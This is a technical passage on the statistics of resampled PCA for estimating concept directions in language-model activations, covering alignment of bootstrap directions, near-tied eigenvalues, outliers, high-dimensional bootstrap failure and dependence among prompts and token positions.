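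Kessler and Levina (2023), in *Computational Inference for Directions in Canonical Correlation Analysis*, compared these alternatives on canonical correlation analysis rather than PCA. Canonical correlation analysis finds pairs of directions, one in each of two sets of variables, along which the data correlate most strongly. It has the same problems with signs and order as PCA. They simulated data sets of 1,000 rows and drew 10,000 resamples from each, aligning them by sign flips, by one-to-one assignment, by Procrustes rotation, or not at all. After Procrustes rotation, the 95% intervals often contained the true value in fewer than 95% of data sets. Of the other options, one-to-one assignment with percentile intervals was the best at detecting coordinates that were truly non-zero. They reached the same conclusion on data simulated to resemble a brain-imaging study.

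This is good evidence against Procrustes rotation, but weaker evidence that one-to-one assignment handles near-ties. The simpler comparison had only one non-zero correlation, so the strong direction had no other strong direction to swap with. In a separate simulation with correlations of 0.9 and 0.8, the intervals from one-to-one assignment widened as the gap narrowed, as they should. Kessler and Levina did not test k-means.

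Fisher and colleagues object to Procrustes rotation because the rotated vectors are no longer solutions to PCA, so their spread does not describe the directions PCA would return from new samples. Procrustes rotation can also hide informative variation between resamples. In Fisher and colleagues' sleep recordings, the second principal direction described an oscillation in brain activity during the first hours of the night, and its intervals were wide enough to suggest that the oscillation might be spurious. But the peaks were present in the individual resamples and only shifted in time, because the second direction was rotating into the third. Projecting each resample onto the full data's subspace also avoids the problem of directions rotating into each other, but Josse, Wager and Husson (2014), in *Confidence Areas for Fixed-Effects PCA*, cite earlier work showing that this underestimates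 the variability.

### The precedent in independent component analysis

Clustering the output of repeated runs is an older idea. Independent component analysis (ICA) splits a recording into sources that are as statistically independent as possible, and its usual algorithms can return different components on each run. *Icasso* (Himberg and Hyvärinen, 2003) runs an ICA algorithm many times, using random starting points, bootstrap resamples, or both, and clusters all the components, with a tight cluster indicating a reliable component.

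They ran ICA 15 times, from different starting points, on a two-minute magnetic recording of brain activity reduced to 20 dimensions. The most compact clusters included eye movements, the heartbeat and a digital watch, all known sources of interference. Another cluster was equally reproducible but had no known explanation, so a stable component need not have a clear meaning.

Icasso differs from EPCA in ways that matter for near-ties. It measures similarity by the absolute correlation between components, so it needs no reflections. It builds a tree of clusters, and the user chooses the number of clusters. Automatic criteria disagreed on the example, giving numbers from 9 to 21. Icasso also scores each cluster by the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to everything outside, so a perfectly compact and isolated cluster scores 1.

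That second term reveals the tie that the mean resultant length missed. With absolute dot products as the similarity, the average within a 90° arc is a fairly high 0.81. But the average between one arc and the next is 0.46, because the arcs touch, so the score is only 0.35. For variances of 10 and 2 with 200 rows, the score would be about 0.95. EPCA users could compute it from vectors they already have.

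Hyvärinen's *ISCTEST* provides code that tests whether components from different data sets, or from two halves of one, resemble each other more than they would by chance. Applied to PCA, such a test could still pass a tied pair, because after the best pairing, two directions from the same plane always have an absolute dot product of at least 0.71, while unrelated vectors in several thousand dimensions have one near 0.

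### When one bag puts two directions in a cluster

The directions from a single bag are perpendicular, so at most one should count as an estimate of any given population direction. K-means does not enforce this, because it ignores which bag each vector came from.

Suppose three eigenvalues are nearly tied and the cluster centres lie along three perpendicular axes and their negatives. One bag returns (0.72, 0.60, 0.35), (0.69, −0.55, −0.47) and (−0.09, 0.58, −0.81). Clustering assigns each vector to the axis on which its coordinate has the largest absolute value. The first two vectors go to the first axis, the third goes to the negative end of the third axis, and none goes to the second axis. The first cluster now averages two perpendicular vectors as if they were repeated measurements of one direction.

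Researchers can detect this by counting the bags that do not contribute exactly one vector to each cluster, and should report the count next to the interval. If it exceeds a few percent of the bags, the clusters do not correspond to separate directions. Matching each bag's vectors one-to-one to the final cluster centres would bring the count to zero, but the clusters would still not correspond to separate directions.

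The matching can fail even when the count is zero. In the two-way tie, each bag's two directions and their reflections point 90° apart, so exactly one of them falls in each 90° arc. Every bag passes, even though the reported directions are arbitrary. The count must therefore be paired with a measure of how well the clusters are separated, such as Icasso's score.

### A few very large activations

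PCA works with squared lengths, so one very long row can create its own principal direction. In the earlier example of 200 rows with variances 10 and 2, suppose the concept direction is the one with variance 10, and we replace one row with a vector of length 60 in a third, perpendicular direction. The new row is about 17 times as long as a typical row. It adds 60²/200, or 18, to the variance in the third direction, so that direction ranks first.

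A bag of 200 rows misses the long row about 37% of the time. EPCA with d = 2 therefore receives two sorts of results:

| Bags | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| 63%, with the long row | the long row's | the concept's |
| 37%, without it | the concept's | the minor one (variance 2) |

The list contains three lines, but k-means has only enough clusters for two lines and their reflections. The grouping with the smallest squared distance within clusters gives the concept direction its own pair of clusters and combines the long row's direction with the minor one. The mean of that mixed cluster points about 30° from the long row and 60° from the minor direction, a direction that no bag produced. Its average variance is about 19, compared with 10 for the concept direction, so EPCA ranks it first. The estimate of the concept direction is still good, but a researcher who takes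 the first direction gets the meaningless blend. Counting bags would not reveal the problem, because every bag contributes one vector to each cluster.

Smaller bags solve only part of this problem. Only about 10% of bags of 20 contain the long row, so if k-means groups the vectors as before, the mixed cluster's mean moves to within about 6° of the minor direction. But the row adds ten times as much variance in a bag of 20 as in a bag of 200, so the cluster's average variance remains about 19 and the cluster still ranks first. Ranking by median variance would correct the order with small bags, but not with bags of 200, most of which contain the long row.

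Dorabiala and colleagues noticed that outliers inflated their estimated variances. They considered the exact values less important than the directions, because the values only rank the directions. For a concept direction, however, that ranking can determine which vector the researcher uses, so inflated variances can lead to the wrong choice. Normalising every difference before PCA prevents this. Without normalisation, the researcher should first look at the row lengths and check whether removing the few longest rows changes the result.

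### Reporting the plane instead of the direction

If two eigenvalues are nearly tied, the data may determine the plane of the two directions well but not the directions within it. Suppose three directions have variances 10, 9 and 1. With 200 rows, the first-order formula gives a typical tilt of only about 2° for the plane of the first two, because both of their variances are far from 1. The plane is the reliable result, so the researcher should report it.

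We can conveniently represent the plane by its projector, the matrix that sends any vector to its nearest point in the plane. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane, the projector is v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ. Flipping the sign of either vector, swapping the two or rotating them together within the plane leaves this matrix unchanged, so we can compare projectors from different bags without first matching their vectors. A single direction v has the projector vvᵀ, which is the same for v and −v.

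*False Discovery and Its Control in Low-Rank Estimation* (Taeb, Shah and Chandrasekaran, 2018) averages the projectors from many subsamples. The eigenvalues of the average lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistently the subsamples include the corresponding direction. The table gives the two largest eigenvalues of the average projector for the *first* principal direction, over repeated samples of 200 rows with only two directions.

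| Variances | Leading eigenvalues of the average projector |
|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 0.998 and 0.002 |
| 10 and 9 | 0.72 and 0.28 |
| equal | 0.50 and 0.50 |

An average close to 1 and 0 means that nearly all samples agree on a direction. In the last row, they agree only on the plane. The calculation uses no clustering, so it cannot create the apparent stability of the 90° arcs. In a real study, a researcher would average over bags instead of fresh samples, and the sample's inflated gap would make the middle row look somewhat better than it should.

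Taeb and colleagues score a unit vector by its average squared projection onto the subspaces from the subsamples, and they call a subspace stable if every unit vector in it scores above a chosen threshold. Their bound on false discoveries is informative only for thresholds above one half. If two directions tie exactly and the researcher keeps one per bag, every direction in their plane scores one half and fails. Keeping two per bag lets each projector cover the plane, which then passes easily.

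The researcher can express the plane's uncertainty in terms of angles by multiplying a bag's projector by the full data's projector and adding up the diagonal entries. The result is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between the two planes. It is 2 if the planes coincide, and 1.97 if they share one direction and differ by 10° in the other. Fisher and colleagues use a similar quantity to build confidence regions for subspaces, which they prefer to intervals for rotated directions.

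Monitoring and steering usually need a single vector, but the plane does not determine one. Szwagier and Pennec suggest rotating the directions within the subspace until they are easier to interpret. In their analysis of 31 photographs of one person, rotating three blurred components produced much clearer facial features. For contrast pairs, a more direct option is to use the labels by projecting the difference of means onto the plane. Computing an error bar for the resulting vector would require repeating both the PCA and the projection on every resample, because the labels, rather than PCA, determine the vector's direction within the plane.

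## Are the intervals correct when the data are independent?

Even if a researcher matches every direction correctly, the result only measures scatter across the bags. This scatter works as an error bar if the bags' directions lie about as far from the full-data direction as the full-data direction lies from the population direction. If the bags are as large as the data set and the rows are independent, which activations often are not, the scatter is about right when the data have few coordinates and many rows. Under the same assumptions, with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred rows, it is right only if a handful of directions account for most of the variance.

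### The classical guarantee

The bootstrap is consistent when the number of coordinates stays fixed, the number of rows grows without limit, and no two population eigenvalues are equal. This means that the distribution of resampled estimates around the full-data estimate converges to the distribution of full-data estimates around the population value. *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) reviews this result for eigenvalues. Fisher and colleagues credit Rudolf Beran and Muni Srivastava with proving in 1985 that confidence cones for directions have the right coverage.

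The guarantee holds because the sample covariance matrix is an average, with one term per row, and the bootstrap works well for averages. If an eigenvalue is well separated, a small change in the matrix produces a nearly proportional change in the direction, so the bootstrap works well for the direction too. This fails when two eigenvalues are exactly equal, because an arbitrarily small change in the matrix can then move the direction anywhere in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors. The bootstrap has a similar problem with the eigenvalues themselves, which *Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA* (Yao and Lopes, 2021) attributes to an eigenvalue not being a differentiable function of the matrix at a tie.

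Smaller bags can fix the bootstrap when eigenvalues are tied, but El Karoui and Purdom note that the bags must still be very large compared with the number of coordinates. With activations, EPCA's small bags rarely meet that condition, and even the full data rarely do. For example, 128 contrast pairs with 4,096 coordinates have 32 coordinates per pair.

### How drawing with replacement changes the noise

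El Karoui and Purdom simulated data in which the number of coordinates, p, is a sizeable fraction of the number of rows, n. Each data set had 1,000 rows and variance 1 in every direction, except for one direction whose variance they could raise. They drew 999 resamples from each data set and recorded the largest eigenvalue of each resample. With Gaussian data and no raised direction, the bootstrap estimate of that eigenvalue's variance was four times the true variance at p/n = 0.1 and up to 60 times at p/n = 0.5. Raising the one direction's variance to about 3.1 greatly reduced the overestimate, but at p/n = 0.5 the estimate was still 2.2 times the true variance.

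Percentile confidence intervals rarely contained the true eigenvalue unless it was quite large, because the sample eigenvalue is biased upwards and resampling does not correct this bias. Intervals of the form "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" usually contained the true eigenvalue, but only because the standard errors were so inflated. These intervals often also contained the no-signal value of 1 when there was a signal.

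El Karoui and Purdom explain these failures by reweighting. Drawing rows with replacement multiplies each row's contribution to the covariance matrix by the number of times it is drawn. About 37% of the rows are never drawn, another 37% are drawn once, and a few are drawn four or five times. In low dimensions, these weights average out because many rows contribute to the variance along any given direction. In high dimensions, independent rows are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the variance along a row's direction comes almost entirely from that row and depends heavily on its weight.

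If the data are 512 rows of pure noise with variance 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, a row's squared length is about 4,096, and the largest variance that PCA finds in the full data is about 14.7. Roughly 85% of bags contain some row at least five times. Such a row adds at least 5 × 4,096/512 = 40 to the variance along its own direction, far above 14.7, so the bag's first direction points roughly along a repeated row. A fresh sample of 512 prompts would contain no such repeats, so the bag approximates it poorly.

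### Effective rank

El Karoui and Purdom prove that there is an exception. If a fixed number of eigenvalues are distinct and exceed all the others by a factor that grows faster than √n, the bootstrap distribution of those large eigenvalues is correct in the limit. The problem is then almost low-dimensional, even if p is as large as n. But the theorem is about eigenvalues, and the 95% intervals that Dorabiala and colleagues show for EPCA are for directions.

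Yao and Lopes replace the sharp distinction between success and failure with a rate. They use the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue:

r = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₚ) / λ₁

The effective rank r equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and p, the number of coordinates, if every direction has the same variance. The theorem compares the bootstrap distribution of the leading eigenvalues' errors with the true distribution. With high probability, the largest difference in probability between the two is at most a constant times r/√n, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for heavy tails. This bound does not depend directly on p, so the bootstrap can work with far more coordinates than rows. The theorem assumes that the rows are independent and that the gaps between the leading eigenvalues are a fixed fraction of the largest eigenvalue.

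The repeated-row calculation gives some intuition for this. A row that appears w times adds variance along its own direction equal to about w/n of the total variance, or w × r/n times the largest eigenvalue. In the noise example, r is 4,096, so five appearances among 512 rows add 40 times the largest population eigenvalue. If r were 9, they would add less than a tenth of it and hardly change the PCA result.

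Yao and Lopes checked the theory on data with 10 to 200 coordinates and 50 to 500 rows, using intervals meant to contain all five leading eigenvalues 95% of the time. When the jth eigenvalue was proportional to 1/j^1.3, coverage was accurate even with far fewer rows than coordinates, and the number of coordinates, p, made almost no difference. When the eigenvalues decayed more slowly, as 1/j^0.7, and the data had 200 coordinates and fewer than 200 rows, the coverage of intervals built on a logarithmic scale was clearly below 95%, while two alternatives tended to be too wide. Yao and Lopes point out that the simulations in which El Karoui and Purdom saw the bootstrap fail had an effective rank of the same order as p, so the two papers do not conflict.

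For contrast pairs scaled to equal length, the effective rank r is one divided by the first direction's share of the variance, so a share of 20% means an effective rank of 5. Using the sample share tends to underestimate r, because the largest sample eigenvalue is biased upwards. Yao and Lopes suggest estimating an upper bound instead, such as the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. They describe r/√n as a conceptual diagnostic. Since the constant is unknown, we can use it to spot possible problems but not to confirm that an interval is correct.

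A modified bootstrap may work for weaker signals. Xie (2026), in *Multiplier Bootstrap and Edge Phase Transitions of High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, multiplies the rows by continuous random weights instead of drawing them with replacement. With suitable weights, this method gives the right distribution for the largest eigenvalues once they are well above n^(1/4), where earlier theory required n^(1/2). For 512 rows those powers are about 5 and 23, but they are growth rates, not cut-offs. This result, too, covers only eigenvalues.

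### Why a direction is harder than an eigenvalue

An estimated eigenvalue can only be too high or too low, but an estimated direction in 4,096 dimensions can tilt slightly towards each of the 4,095 others, and these small errors add up. The simplest model of this, called a spiked model, has variance 1 + ℓ along the concept direction v and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to v. Its covariance matrix is I + ℓvvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix.

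Write γ for p/n. Donoho and Feldman (2022), in *Optimal Eigenvalue Shrinkage in the Semicircle Limit*, set out what PCA does in this model when p and n grow together. The squared cosine of the angle between the first sample direction and v tends to

(1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ)  if ℓ is greater than √γ, and to 0 otherwise.

When ℓ is below the threshold √γ, the concept's variance does not stand out from the variances that noise produces by chance, and the first sample direction is asymptotically perpendicular to v. When ℓ is above √γ, the sample direction is partly aligned with v, but the angle between them shrinks to zero only if γ/ℓ does. The first sample eigenvalue is also too large, tending to (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ) instead of 1 + ℓ.

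Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates and ℓ is 10, so the concept direction has 11 times the variance of any other. With 512 rows, γ is 8 and the squared cosine is (1 − 0.08)/(1 + 0.8) = 0.51, which corresponds to an angle of about 44°. With 128 rows, γ is 32 and the squared cosine is (1 − 0.32)/(1 + 3.2) = 0.16, or about 66°.

| Rows | γ | Largest eigenvalue from noise alone | First sample eigenvalue (truth: 11) | Angle from v |
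|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 4.0 | 12.1 | 18° |
| 512 | 8 | 14.7 | 19.8 | 44° |
| 128 | 32 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 66° |
| 40 | 102 | 123.6 | 123.6 | 90° |

Getting within 10° would take about 14,500 rows. These angles are nearly the same from one sample to the next because the error is the sum of thousands of small independent tilts. *Principal component error in high-dimensional factor models* (2026) proves something similar in a different setting, where the angle settles to a limit as the number of coordinates grows, even if the number of rows stays fixed. This happens because independent noise vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. So a researcher can predict the size of the error but not its direction. They could subtract a known bias of 8.8 from an eigenvalue of 19.8, but they would not know which way to turn a direction that is 44° off.

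The bootstrap would give an angle of about 86° here, not 44°. The variance along the full data's first direction is 19.8, while a row that appears five times in a bag produces a variance of about 40 along its own direction. Most bags therefore return something close to a repeated row, and a typical row is about 86° from the full-data direction. The confidence cone would cover nearly the whole space. It would contain v, but readers would think the data held no information about v, when the estimate captures half of v's squared length.

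### What resampling cannot reach

Every bag's directions lie in the span of the original rows, so, as Fisher and colleagues point out, resampling cannot show any error outside that span. This doesn't matter when there are more rows than coordinates, because the rows then normally span the whole space. But with 512 rows in 4,096 dimensions, every bag's directions lie in the same subspace of at most 512 dimensions.

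In the spiked model, when p exceeds n, the squared cosine of the angle between v and the nearest vector in the span of the rows tends to (1 + ℓ)/(γ + ℓ). For ℓ = 10 and 512 rows this is 11/18, so the nearest vector is about 39° from v. For 128 rows it is 11/42, or about 59°. The full errors were 44° and 66°, so most of the error lies outside the span. However many bags are used, neither a single bag's direction nor EPCA's average can be closer to v than the nearest vector in the span, because both are weighted sums of the original rows.

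A confidence cone can still have the right width. It uses only the size of the bags' angles, and it extends equally in all directions, including those outside the span. If the effective rank is small compared with n, the bags' directions vary within the span by about as much as the full-data direction differs overall from the population direction. The cone is then a fair summary of the error, even though no individual bag gives the error's direction.

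The restriction also lets Fisher and colleagues run each PCA in only n dimensions. With the full data's principal directions as the axes, the first coordinate of a bag's first direction is its dot product with the full-data direction, which is the only number needed to compute the cone. So a researcher with 128 contrast pairs can work with 128 × 128 tables and never construct the bags' 4,096-coordinate vectors.

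### How real activations differ from the spiked model

The spiked model gives every background direction the same variance, but language model activations usually have a few very strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones. This should make PCA considerably more accurate than it is under the spiked model. The table compares the spiked model with three spectra in which the jth variance falls as a power of j, as in the simulations by Yao and Lopes. All four cases have 4,096 dimensions and 512 independent Gaussian rows. The first angle comes from the limiting formula, and the others come from the first-order formula for the tilt, summed over all the other directions.

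| Variances | Effective rank r | r/√512 | Typical error of the first direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 once, then 1 | 373 | 16 | 44° |
| 1/j^0.7 | 38 | 1.7 | 17° |
| 1/j | 8.9 | 0.39 | 8° |
| 1/j^1.3 | 3.7 | 0.16 | 5° |

The number of coordinates is the same in every row, so "4,096 dimensions and 512 prompts" says little about accuracy without the eigenvalues.

Contrast pairs may be less favourable than raw activations because their differences could have a flatter spectrum and a higher effective rank. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other removes much of the variation they share, and the strongest directions in the raw activations probably reflect shared features such as topic and format. A researcher can check the spectra by comparing the eigenvalues of the differences with those of the raw activations.

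Other departures from the model make the intervals worse. Real data may have several strong directions with similar variances, and the concept direction then also mixes with its neighbours. Row lengths may also vary much more than they do in Gaussian data. In El Karoui and Purdom's simulations with no signal and p/n = 0.5, the largest eigenvalue was too high by 1.88 for Gaussian rows but by 14.93 for rows with widely varying lengths. With widely varying lengths, the bootstrap distribution also changed so much between simulated data sets that its average performance hardly mattered. Scaling every difference to length one removes this variation in length.

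### Confidence sets for projectors

Naumov, Spokoiny and Ulyanov (2017) develop bootstrap theory for directions in *Bootstrap Confidence Sets for Spectral Projectors of Sample Covariance*. They work with the projector, which needs no matching across resamples. Their procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the projector from the full data.
2. Draw a random weight for every row from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and recompute the covariance matrix with these weights.
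3. Compute the projector again, and record the squared distance between the two matrices.
4. Repeat many times, and find the distance that 95% of the repetitions stay within.
5. Report all projectors within that distance of the full-data projector.

For a single direction, the squared distance is twice the squared sine of the angle, so the confidence set is again a cone.

Naumov and colleagues prove that the coverage is close to 95% in finite samples, with an error that depends only weakly on p. The proof assumes independent Gaussian rows with mean zero, and a gap between the eigenvalue of interest and its neighbours. It also requires that the total variance divided by the gap, multiplied by roughly √(log n/n) + √(log p/n), be at most about one. This last condition is so strict that in one of their simulations, with 500 coordinates and leading eigenvalues of 36 and 30, the quantity is still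 about 26 at 3,000 rows.

The simulated coverage was much better than that condition would suggest. With 100 coordinates and leading eigenvalues of 25.7 and 15.8, the median coverage of a nominal 95% set was 96.1% for 100 rows, 94.2% for 300 and 95.2% for 3,000. When they set the two leading eigenvalues equal and estimated the plane instead, coverage fell from 99.1% at 100 rows to 95.0% at 3,000. In the example with 500 coordinates it was 97.7% at 100 rows and 95.1% at 3,000. (The medians printed for 300, 500 and 1,000 rows in that example are identical at all six confidence levels, which looks like a copying error.)

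The coverage of the "95%" sets varied considerably around these medians. Naumov and colleagues calculated the coverage separately for the threshold from each of 50 simulated data sets. With 500 coordinates and 300 rows, the middle half of those values spanned 14 percentage points. A set can also have good coverage without being informative. In the same example, the first-order formula puts the typical error at about 10° with 3,000 rows. With 100 rows, the error is too large for the formula to apply, so a cone that covers the truth must be extremely wide.

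Later work reports mixed results for the normal weights. About 16% of them are negative, so the reweighted matrix may not be a valid covariance matrix. *The joint density of top k sample eigenvectors and principal subspace inference* (2026) gives this as one possible reason the method was too conservative in its simulations, where median coverage at a nominal 95% rose from 95.2% to 99.1% as the number of rows increased. The same paper derives an exact calibration that needs no bootstrap for Gaussian data with one variance inside the subspace and another outside it.

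The Gaussian assumption, at least, is not essential. *Quantitative limit theorems and bootstrap approximations for empirical spectral projectors* (2022) obtains bootstrap approximations under mild conditions on the moments and on how fast the eigenvalues decay. It measures difficulty by the relative rank, which counts a competing direction more heavily the closer its variance is to that of the direction of interest. This suits directions better than the effective rank, which does not account for nearly equal eigenvalues. *Inference and Uncertainty Quantification for Streaming $r$-PCA* (2026) studies an algorithm that processes rows one at a time. In a simulation with 5,000 rows and 500 coordinates, a bootstrap with random weights matched the true distribution of the subspace error more closely when the eigenvalues decayed faster. Most concept directions are estimated from far fewer rows per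 coordinate.

### Correcting the bias

If the bootstrap is unreliable, a researcher can instead estimate the error from the eigenvalues, after checking that the leading eigenvalue stands out from the noise. In *Bias-Corrected Multiplier Bootstrap Inference for Spectral Edges of Large Covariance Matrices*, Ding, Hu and Xie (2026) construct a confidence interval for the largest eigenvalue that noise alone would produce. They pick an eigenvalue far enough down the list to be noise and recompute it many times with random weights on the rows. The weights have mean 1 and vary much less than the counts in an ordinary bag, which keeps the effects of repeated rows small. Reweighting still shifts the eigenvalue, so they measure the average shift and subtract it. Sample eigenvalues above the interval's upper end count as signal. With 40 rows in the spiked example, the first eigenvalue should fail this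 test, so a cone around its direction would be pointless.

When an eigenvalue stands out from the background, a researcher can estimate the typical angle. In the spiked model with 512 rows, the first sample eigenvalue would be about 19.8 over a background of variance 1. Solving (1 + ℓ)(1 + 8/ℓ) = 19.8 gives ℓ = 10, and the formula for the squared cosine then gives 44°. *Augmented James-Stein estimation for leading eigenvectors and eigenspaces in high dimensions* (Seong, Hong and Jung, 2026) uses an existing estimator that does the same for unequal background variances. The estimator needs only the sample eigenvalues, and it converges to the true cosine as p and n grow together, provided that the rows are independent and the eigenvalue is far enough above the background. For a high-dimensional concept direction, this seems a better starting point than the spread of bags.

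Seong and colleagues then use the estimated angle to improve the direction itself. The sample alone cannot remove the error, so they bring in a target, a direction or subspace the researcher chose beforehand, for example from an earlier study. They shrink the part of the sample direction that lies outside the target, by an amount that depends on the estimated angle and on how much of the sample direction lies inside the target. If PCA is 44° from the population direction and an honesty vector from an earlier set of prompts is 45° from it, their formula gives a combined direction 35° away. With an unrelated target, the method reduces to ordinary PCA in the limit. The theory treats the target as fixed, so a difference of means from the same contrast pairs would not qualify.

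*Recovery Limits for Eigenvector Alignment in HDLSS Spiked Covariance Models* (Gurdogan and Shkolnik, 2026) gives a simpler estimate of the angle for very small samples. If there is one strong direction and the number of rows stays fixed while the number of coordinates grows, the squared cosine of the angle is approximately one minus the ratio of the average remaining non-zero eigenvalue to the first. This requires the strong variance to grow in proportion to the number of coordinates. Otherwise, the estimated angle is too small. In the spiked example, it is 39° instead of 44° for 512 rows, and 56° instead of 66° for 128.

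Gurdogan and Shkolnik also prove that, with two or more strong directions, no estimator can reliably recover the individual population directions across all the models they consider, even if the researcher already knows the subspace those directions span and the strength of each one. The researcher can still tell from the eigenvalues how well each sample direction aligns with that subspace as a whole.

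Corrections for individual coordinates need stronger assumptions. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Higher-Order Entrywise Eigenvectors Analysis of Low-Rank Random Matrices*, study a fixed signal matrix with independent noise in each entry. They split an eigenvector's error into a part proportional to the noise, which averages to zero, and a part proportional to the noise matrix squared, which causes bias. They then subtract an estimate of the bias from each coordinate, and show that a bootstrap of the residual noise approximates the corrected coordinate's distribution more accurately than a normal curve does. The method requires the signal to be much stronger than the noise. Its independence assumption is doubtful for activations, because a layer's coordinates are still correlated after the concept's contribution is removed.

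## How far are neural activations from independent draws?

The coverage results so far assume independent rows. Activations usually aren't independent, because researchers build many prompts from the same parts and a model computes each token's activation partly from the tokens before it. How much this matters depends on what the rows share.

### Twenty templates and fifty statements

Suppose a researcher writes 20 templates, each with an honest and a dishonest version of an instruction, followed by a blank for a statement. The researcher puts each of 50 statements into every template, reads the activations at five token positions, and subtracts the dishonest version's activations from the honest version's. Each combination of template, statement and token position is one contrast pair.

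| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | … | Statement 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 5 rows | 5 rows | … | 5 rows |
| Template 2 | 5 rows | 5 rows | … | 5 rows |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| Template 20 | 5 rows | 5 rows | … | 5 rows |

The grid has 1,000 pairs and 5,000 rows, but the researcher independently drew only 20 templates and 50 statements, which are the sampling units.

The five rows in a cell are nested within a single pair, so they share its template and statement. They also have an order, and rows at neighbouring positions tend to resemble each other more than distant ones do, which is called serial dependence. Templates and statements are crossed, meaning that every template occurs with every statement. A given pair shares its template with 49 other pairs, its statement with 19, and neither with the remaining 931. Even so, we can't divide the pairs into separate groups that have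 no templates or statements in common. The largest set in which no two pairs share a template or statement has only 20 pairs, one from each template.

Sampling several answers per question adds another level of nesting. If a researcher samples ten answers to each of 100 questions, the 1,000 answers cover only 100 questions. The ten answers to a question are independent given that question, but they all depend on it.

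Statements can also share a topic or a source text. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged the activations over each sequence of text, subtracted the overall mean, and compared sequences by cosine similarity. The sequences formed clusters that matched documents or topics. For GPT-2 on web text, the average similarity was 0.44 within clusters and 0.10 between them. For Llama 2, the averages were 0.43 and 0.17. So if several of the 50 statements come from one article, they probably provide less information than the same number of unrelated statements.

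### What subtraction cancels

The two halves of a contrast pair share nearly everything. This dependence is useful because subtracting one half from the other cancels what they share, which leaves a less noisy difference than two unrelated prompts would give. It is a problem only if the researcher counts the halves as separate rows. For example, the midpoint variant in EasySteer turns each pair into two rows that are exact negatives, and both contribute the same information to PCA. A thousand pairs then give 2,000 rows but no more information than 1,000 rows would.

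Subtraction does not cancel a template's influence on the concept itself. An instruction to pretend to be an honest person and an instruction to answer as a truthful expert may shift the activations in somewhat different directions. We can write the difference for template i and statement j as

dᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the average effect of the concept, aᵢ is the template's departure from it, bⱼ is the statement's departure, and eᵢⱼ is the rest. All 50 differences from template i contain the same aᵢ.

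Multiplying each difference by a random +1 or −1 hides this dependence but doesn't remove it. The product of two rows then averages zero, so the rows look uncorrelated. But PCA multiplies each row by itself, which cancels the sign, and all 50 rows still contain aᵢ. Any check for dependence should therefore use the original differences.

### Autocorrelation between positions

The most detailed measurements of dependence between tokens come from Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*. For each layer, they define the autocorrelation

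c(τ) = E[φ_{T−τ} · φ_T]

Here φ_T is the activation at the last token of a text, φ_{T−τ} is the activation τ tokens earlier, τ is the lag, and E is the average over texts. Before the dot product is taken, the average activation at each position is subtracted and the activations are rescaled so that their average squared length is one. The result is 1 if the two activations always coincide, and 0 if they are independent. A value of 0 does not prove independence, because the measure only detects content that the model represents along similar directions at both positions.

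Cagnetta and Acevedo measured this autocorrelation on 500 texts at a time in Gemma 2 9B and four other models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M). In the shallowest layers, it fell away within a few tokens. Deeper layers had higher values at any given lag, although this ordering was noisier in Pythia. In the deepest layers, the autocorrelation levelled off above zero and stayed there across the whole text. They limited extreme coordinates before measuring, but repeating the measurement on Gemma 2 9B without this step gave the same pattern.

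The plateau and the decay are different kinds of dependence. Cagnetta and Acevedo separated them by splitting each activation into the mean of its text and a deviation from that mean. Subtracting the text's mean removed the plateau. Shuffling the positions within each text removed the decay, which is the serial part of the dependence, and left only a plateau. The height of this plateau is almost exactly the share of the variance that lies between texts, which is the nested part. Summed over lags, the serial part grew through the first half of the network and then roughly levelled off, while the plateau was highest in the deepest layers.

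Choosing tokens that are far apart can reduce the serial part but can't remove the plateau, because even the first and last sentences of a text share its mean. Subtracting each text's mean would remove the plateau, but if an instruction to be honest affects the whole answer, it would also remove much of the concept.

Two other measurements also show strong dependence within a prompt, though both are harder to interpret. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tried to reconstruct each activation in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as a weighted sum of earlier activations from the same text. The activations at the 500 preceding tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. Not all of this is dependence, because 500 activations from an unrelated text would also explain some of the variance by covering many of the strongest directions in the space.

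*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) computed the covariance between token positions within single multiple-choice prompts, using 14 models and 12 benchmarks. In the middle layers, the tokens of a prompt varied along only a few shared patterns (low rank), and in later layers the variation spread out again. This suggests that many token rows from a middle layer contain few distinct patterns. But one token with a very large activation could also produce low rank, so low rank alone does not prove that the tokens repeat each other.

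### Which directions persist

The autocorrelation sums over all directions, but an error bar is for a particular one. Sparse autoencoders help separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and it is active at a token if its coefficient there is non-zero.

Cagnetta and Acevedo counted how many tokens in a row a feature stays active, using the 1,000 features in each layer that were active on the most tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the average run grew from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones. When they shuffled the positions within each text, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so the growth came mainly from the order of the tokens rather than from features being active more often. Runs this short can't by themselves produce a plateau that spans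 the whole text. The plateau depends on how often a feature is active in a text, whether or not the occurrences are adjacent.

Across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, the average run length had a correlation of 0.86 with the autocorrelation summed over lags. Subtracting each text's mean raised this correlation to 0.94. The subtraction raised the correlation in most models, but lowered it from 0.60 to 0.54 in Gemma 2 9B on the same corpus. These correlations are only modest evidence, because any two quantities that grow with depth will be correlated across layers.

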